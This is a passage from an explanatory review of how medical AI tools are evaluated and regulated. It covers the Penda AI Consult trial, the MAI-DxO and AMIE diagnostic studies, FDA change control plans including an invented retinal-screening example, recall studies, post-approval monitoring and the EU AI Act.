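Two deaths reported during the first study show how dangerous it can be when nobody acts on an alert. One patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, saw a clinician in the group without the tool. The software was running in shadow mode and raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs that the clinician could not see. The other patient, an infant with low oxygen, saw a clinician who had the tool. It recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not yet appear reliably on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

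Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to AI Consult. With no serious event attributed to the tool among 4,693 patients, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about one in 1,600 patients. Even if the reviewers recognised every harm the tool caused, the trial could not rule out a rate that would mean about 250 serious harms across 400,000 visits a year. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their trial was not designed to detect rare harms.

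### MAI-DxO and published cases

Language models' scores on written cases are much more striking. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The system then asks questions and orders medical tests until it commits to a diagnosis. A second language model holds the full case and answers the requests, and a third compares the diagnosis with the published one.

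MAI-DxO makes one language model play the roles of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper options and one checks the others' work. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model alone identified an antibiotic as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitiser first and made the correct diagnosis for $795.

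| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors (56 most recent cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The comparison puts the doctors at a disadvantage. All were generalists, who in practice would refer many of these patients to a specialist, and they were not allowed to search online or use other outside resources.

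A larger problem is that the journal publishes cases because they are difficult and instructive. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test could not measure false alarms. In an ordinary clinic, where each of these diseases is rare, most of a system's warnings could be false alarms, as in retinal screening.

Information is also easier to get in the simulation than in a clinic. The second model answers every clear question immediately and, if the published case lacks a test result, makes one up that fits the rest of the case. Real records have gaps, and in three of the 12 safety reports from the first Penda study, AI Consult could not have helped because the notes lacked the necessary information or the patient had left early. The test also counts the dollar cost of each investigation but not how long it takes, so a system incurs no penalty for waiting days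 for a biopsy, even if the patient would have deteriorated in the meantime.

Some of the cases may have been in the models' training data. To check for this, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases until they had finished the design. Most of these had appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the high scores, but the test still provides little evidence of how well MAI-DxO would diagnose ordinary patients.

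### AMIE with patients in a clinic

Google's AMIE system (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text. In earlier tests with actors playing patients, it matched primary care doctors and did better in some respects. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested it with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment and received a list of possible diagnoses to discuss. The clinician could read the conversation before the visit.

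A doctor watched every conversation and could stop it if there was a risk of harm. The doctors never had to do so, but they added a question or a correction three times. By the same 3/n rule, 100 conversations without a stop show only that the rate of such stops is below about 3%. The clinic had already sent emergency cases elsewhere, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint.

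AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was correct in 56%. Physicians who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE and the clinic's staff about equally on their diagnoses and on the safety of their treatment plans. They rated the staff's plans as more practical and better value.

These comparisons are not fully independent, because many of the clinicians had read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis. The reference standard has the same problem, because in 52 of the 98 cases analysed, no test confirmed the final diagnosis and it rested on clinical judgement. If a clinician adopted a wrong diagnosis from AMIE, the study could have counted both AMIE and the clinician as correct. AMIE tended to be more accurate in these 52 cases than in those confirmed by a test, but the 52 may have been easier, so the gap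 does not prove that AMIE influenced the diagnoses.

### Advice that can change from one run to the next

ACAS X always gives the same advice for the same inputs, but a language model may not. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. Before each pick, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

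The Penda trial used a temperature of 0.1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. This temperature raises their ratio, 1.5, to the tenth power, which gives about 58, so the software picks the more likely token 98.3% of the time. If an answer contains 20 choices this close, there is a 29% chance that the software picks the less likely token at least once. Often this changes only the wording, but if the choice is between "red" and "yellow", it determines whether the clinician has to read the advice.

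AI Consult gave about seven or eight replies per visit in the first study, so a later reply could contradict an earlier one. One clinician complained that it "keeps on changing the approach of management". New information in the notes may have justified some of those changes. To distinguish justified changes from inconsistency, a tester would need to submit the same record many times and count how often the colour or the recommended action changed.

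### Inputs, outputs and uses without fixed limits

IDx-DR accepts four photographs from one type of camera and reports one of a few results, while AI Consult accepts whatever a clinician types about any complaint and replies in free text. Penda requires each reply to include a colour, a reason and an action, but it cannot list every reply in advance. A computer can count how often a retinal program is right, but written advice has to be judged by experts, who often disagree, or by another language model, which may make the same mistakes as the first.

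Covering many diseases also requires more evidence. If each disease needs about 300 cases to show a miss rate below 1%, then 500 diseases need 150,000 cases, and those of rare diseases could take decades to collect. The Penda studies avoided this by measuring errors across all visits together. The average error rate could be low even if the tool were unreliable for a dangerous condition that clinics seldom see. In one safety report from the first study, for example, AI Consult had not suggested a safer alternative to a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

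### A model that belongs to another company

OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's parameters, so Penda sends its records to OpenAI's servers and cannot keep its own copy of the model it tested. Agweyu and colleagues identify the model as the May 2025 release, but they enrolled their first patients on 22 April, so either the model changed during the trial or the label is inexact. The first study ended in April, so it must have used an earlier release under the same name.

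The AMIE team also switched models after 50 patients, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because Google's servers were responding too slowly. The researchers expected little loss of quality, but the reported accuracy combines results from both models.

Clinics may want to change models because newer ones do better on tests. OpenAI reports that performance on HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, doubled between GPT-4o and o3. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that Penda could easily substitute another model. A more capable model would probably make fewer medical mistakes, but it might also raise more alerts or reply too late to be useful. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark at one point in time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

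A new prompt can change the advice even when the model stays the same. In the first two weeks of the Penda study, while the team was still rewriting the prompt, clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the replies they rated. That share later fell to between 4% and 7%. Penda could test a new model or prompt in shadow mode by running it on current patients and comparing its alerts with the old ones before any clinician saw them.

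### Which tools count as medical devices

Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult was outside its scope. Ethics committees and county authorities approved the trial, and an independent board monitored its safety. This oversight of the research did not amount to approving the product for routine use.

The US FDA's conditions for exempting decision support software also apply to language models. AI Consult would probably have difficulty meeting the condition that clinicians can review the basis of the advice. The model generates the reason for each alert in the same way as the advice itself, so the reason may not reflect how the model produced the advice. Some red alerts also concern emergencies, such as the infant with low oxygen, in which the FDA considers there is too little time for a review. A system such as AMIE, which suggests diagnoses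 directly to patients, would not qualify in that form because the exemption covers only advice to health professionals.

Device approval also depends on a stated intended use. OpenAI supplies GPT-4o for general purposes, and the Penda prompt instructs it to give medical advice. Regulators would therefore have to assess the model, the prompt and the record software together, although OpenAI controls only the model.

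## Approving medical software that changes after approval

The FDA authorises the version of a diagnostic program that the maker tested. By contrast, Penda could change the model behind AI Consult at any time because no device regulator had reviewed the tool. If the maker of an authorised program retrains it, the accuracy figures in the FDA's file describe a version that clinics no longer use. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* notes that a program that keeps learning could diverge from the version the agency reviewed. Leaving the program unchanged is also risky, because changes in scanners, patients and treatments can cause distribution shift.

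Traditionally, makers submit a new application for each significant change, which is slow. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 510(k) applications for such devices took a median of 151 days in 2024. At that rate, a maker that retrained its program every six months would wait about 300 days a year for clearance.

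A predetermined change control plan avoids this wait. The maker describes future changes in its original application, the FDA reviews them along with the device, and the maker can then carry them out without applying again. The FDA raised the idea in a discussion paper in 2019, and at the end of 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans. According to the National Law Review, the agency issued its first guidance on plans for AI on 4 December 2024 and the current final version on 18 August 2025.

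### What a plan contains

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends a plan with three parts: a description of each planned modification, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The guidance covers devices that take the 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval route.

The FDA also published a draft in 2024 on plans for all kinds of device, with more detail on what a plan may include. King & Spalding, a law firm, reports that the plan becomes part of the device's authorisation and should list only a few specific changes that the maker can verify. A maker therefore cannot ask for permission to "improve the algorithm". Ropes & Gray (2024), another law firm, adds that the protocol must set pass marks in advance and show which tests apply to each change.

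According to The FDA Group, a consultancy, the draft excludes changes that add new patient populations, may need new clinical data, or address a safety problem or a recall. A maker could therefore use a plan to make a routine improvement but not to correct a dangerous fault, which the FDA would want to examine separately.

Here is an invented plan for a program that reads retinal photographs:

| Part of the plan | Invented rule |
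|---|---|
| Planned modification | Retrain the program once, adding photographs from a second camera. The intended patients, the definition of disease and the form of the result stay the same |
| Protocol: test set | An outside laboratory holds sealed photographs of 2,000 patients, 400 of them with disease (300 photographed with the first camera and 100 with the second). It tests the retrained program once |
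| Protocol: overall minimum | Sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 85% |
| Protocol: subgroup minimum | Sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 80% with each camera and in each age group |
| Protocol: rolling back | Specialists recheck 500 randomly chosen negative results a month. If they find disease in 25 or more, all clinics return to the old version |
| Impact assessment | Clinics with the second camera could start screening, but the program might get worse with the first. The separate minimum for each camera limits this risk |

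Suppose the retrained program finds 356 of the 400 patients with disease, a sensitivity of 89%. It finds 279 of the 300 imaged with the first camera (93%) but 77 of the 100 imaged with the second (77%). The program passes the overall test but fails the subgroup test, so the maker cannot release it. Without the subgroup rule, clinics with the second camera would receive a program that misses almost a quarter of their cases.

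Suppose instead that the program passes every test, with an overall sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 90%, and a fifth of the clinics' patients have the disease. About 3% of its negative results will be wrong, so the specialists should find about 15 missed cases a month. If sensitivity fell to 75%, they would find about 32. A limit of 25 missed cases a month would detect that fall in roughly nine months out of ten and raise a false alarm in about one month in 100.

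Rolling back helps only if the update caused the problem. If accuracy fell because the clinics' patients had changed, the old version might do no better. The old version was also never trained on photographs from the second camera, so clinics that had bought that camera would have to send their images to a specialist.

### Why the test set stays sealed

The invented plan allows only one test because a program can pass by luck. A program whose true sensitivity with the second camera is 77% has about a 28% chance of finding at least 80 of the 100 cases. If the maker could test five slightly different versions, each with a true sensitivity of 77%, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 80%. The best of the five scores would average about 82%.

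Versions of the same program share many mistakes, and here they would also be tested on the same patients, so the real inflation from picking the best score would be smaller. But the inflation grows if the maker can see which patients the program got wrong and adjusts the next version to fix those errors. The program then gets better at the test without necessarily getting better with new patients.

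Using new patients for each attempt solves the problem but is expensive. If a fifth of patients have the disease, finding another 100 cases requires photographing about 500 people with the second camera.

### An update to a lung scan program

IMVARIA has already used such a plan for Fibresolve, its software that reads CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that doctors otherwise sometimes need a surgical biopsy to confirm. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes the company, describes the change from version 1 to version 2.

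IMVARIA's update added a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If the breathing measurement is missing, the software uses version 1. IMVARIA had to show that the update's sensitivity was above 30% and its specificity above 80%, and that neither had fallen by ten percentage points or more.

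| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease found | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The ten-point margin is generous for a program with a sensitivity of 41%, because an update could pass while missing nearly a quarter of the cases that version 1 finds. Sensitivity could also fall a few points with each update if the maker compared each version only with the one before it. The 30% minimum would eventually stop the decline, but comparing every update with the original version would stop it sooner.

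Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues tested version 2 on the same 300 patients whose data had supported the authorisation of version 1, which makes the two versions easier to compare. None of the patients were in the training data. However, IMVARIA already knew how version 1 had performed on them when it built version 2. Reusing the set once probably does little harm, but the results would become less reliable if the company also used it to choose versions 3, 4 and 5.

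### How many devices have plans and trials

The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counted 1,614 authorisations by September 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96%) came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. About three-quarters were in radiology.

Few of these devices have a change plan. Almarie and colleagues found that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. IntuitionLabs, a software company, puts the share at 10.2% of new clearances in 2025. The two counts come from different reviewers, so the difference does not show that plans became less common. Most makers still have to decide whether each change needs a new application.

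Published clinical evidence is also limited. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 devices and none for 218. For the other 180, it was unclear from the public documents whether there had been one.

Prospective trials are much rarer. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only 34 devices with a registered trial. They call these trials prospective, but their table lists four as retrospective. About 62% were observational, so at most 13 could have been randomised. Three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness.

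The title overstates the result, because Abulibdeh and colleagues counted only trials that an FDA summary linked to. An independent trial of a product already on sale, such as MASAI, could easily be missing from the count. Not every device needs a trial that measures deaths. A program that sharpens a scan or measures the size of an organ might need only an accuracy test. The count is better evidence of how little a hospital can learn from the public file than of how many devices researchers have tested.

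### What the recall studies found

A recall can mean withdrawing a product or correcting it where it is. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls in total, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. That figure counts repeat recalls of the same device separately, and only 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year.

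After adjusting for medical specialty, type of company and year of clearance, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Another possibility is that such companies sell more units, which gives users more chances to discover a fault.

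Ren and colleagues found that 43 of their 903 devices had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one, but the gap narrowed when they took other characteristics into account. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The plausible ranges mostly overlap, at 1.6% to 16.8% without a study and 1.2% to 12.7% with one.

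The clearest difference was between products that combine software with hardware, which had a recall rate of 12.1%, and software sold by itself, at 2.1%, so some recalls may be unrelated to the learned component. Problems with how people used the device had one of the strongest links with recalls among the reported problems, although that estimate is also imprecise.

Low recall rates are weak evidence that diagnostic programs are accurate, because somebody has to notice an error before a maker can recall the product. Makers can also correct a fault through an ordinary software update, which the 2025 study counted only if the FDA's records listed it as a recall.

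### Whether approval by similarity passes on weak evidence

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that gaps in the evidence carry over from one generation of products to the next under the 510(k) route, because makers compare each new device with an earlier one, called a predicate. The devices cleared in 2024 relied on 141 different main predicates. Almarie and colleagues found that 137 of these had also come through the 510(k) route, and that 50 did not use machine learning.

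For example, suppose the first device finds 90% of cases, and each later device is accepted if it comes within three percentage points of its predicate. After five generations, a device that finds only 75% of cases could be on sale, even though every comparison looked acceptable.

The FDA says it does not rely on the comparison alone. The agency says the listed devices have met its requirements, including a review of their overall safety and effectiveness and of whether the study populations were suitably diverse, in a statement quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. The accuracy study it commonly expects for diagnostic programs would reveal the decline in the example. Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that a lack of published evidence does not prove that the FDA's oversight is poor.

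They also cite the Epic Sepsis Model as an example of the harm weak validation can cause. That model reached hospitals without FDA review, so its failures are not evidence for or against the 510(k) route.

Outsiders will find the reply hard to check. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries from 2024 gave both sensitivity and specificity, and 26 gave the race or ethnicity of the people tested. Some of the devices do not make a yes-or-no finding, so sensitivity does not apply to them, but a hospital comparing two diagnostic programs may still be unable to find the figures it needs. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests, or granting temporary clearances that lapse unless the maker provides confirming data. A temporary clearance would let products reach patients early while giving makers a reason to finish the research.

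### Monitoring after approval

The FDA has not finished its guidance on how makers should manage AI devices over their whole life. It published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025, which was still labeled "Not for implementation" in July 2026. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the draft discusses plans for detecting changes in the data a device receives and for responding to safety problems.

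Public monitoring currently depends heavily on people reporting problems. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of adverse events and the safety notices that European law requires manufacturers to issue. They found nothing in either source for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that had been recalled.

Malfunction reports can also be hard to interpret. TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's nose and sinuses. Its maker added machine learning in 2021, after about three years on the market. According to a Reuters investigation reprinted in bGlobal's *Да пуснем ли AI в операционната зала*, the FDA had received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions before the change and at least 100 by late 2025. At least ten patients were reportedly injured, including two who had strokes.

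Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused the injuries. The reports are too incomplete to establish the cause, and without the number of operations in each period, nobody can calculate whether malfunctions became more frequent. A plan requiring the maker to record errors per operation before and after the change could have made that calculation possible.

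Monitoring may become more important for devices built on language models. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which includes such models. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. It is also considering a test modelled on how physicians are trained and assessed. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that makers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product, which would matter for a tool like AI Consult.

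The paper sets no requirements. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, but warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Accepting more uncertainty before approval is safe only if monitoring finds errors quickly, and the recall data give little reason to assume that it does.

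### The European rules

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, independent organisations authorised by governments, called notified bodies, assess most diagnostic software. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that these bodies also oversee changes to a device, together with the maker's quality management system.

The EU AI Act adds a second set of rules, which treat AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but changes that the maker defined and documented at the first assessment are exempt. This exemption resembles the American plan, but the Act does not specify how much detail the maker must give. The Medical Device Regulation also has no direct equivalent of a "substantial modification", so a maker that retrains a program may have to assess the same change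 under two different tests.

Medical device makers have an extra year to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, which were originally due to apply to their products from 2 August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation continues to apply in the meantime.

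Regulators are also trying to make change plans more consistent across countries. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that an international forum of device regulators issued guidance in 2026 on change plans for software. The guidance could help a maker prepare one set of evidence for several authorities, but each authority would still decide whether to accept that evidence.

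Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes rules under the EU's aviation safety law. EASA's proposals are part of that work, so the manufacturer of a cockpit system that uses machine learning would meet those requirements through aviation certification.
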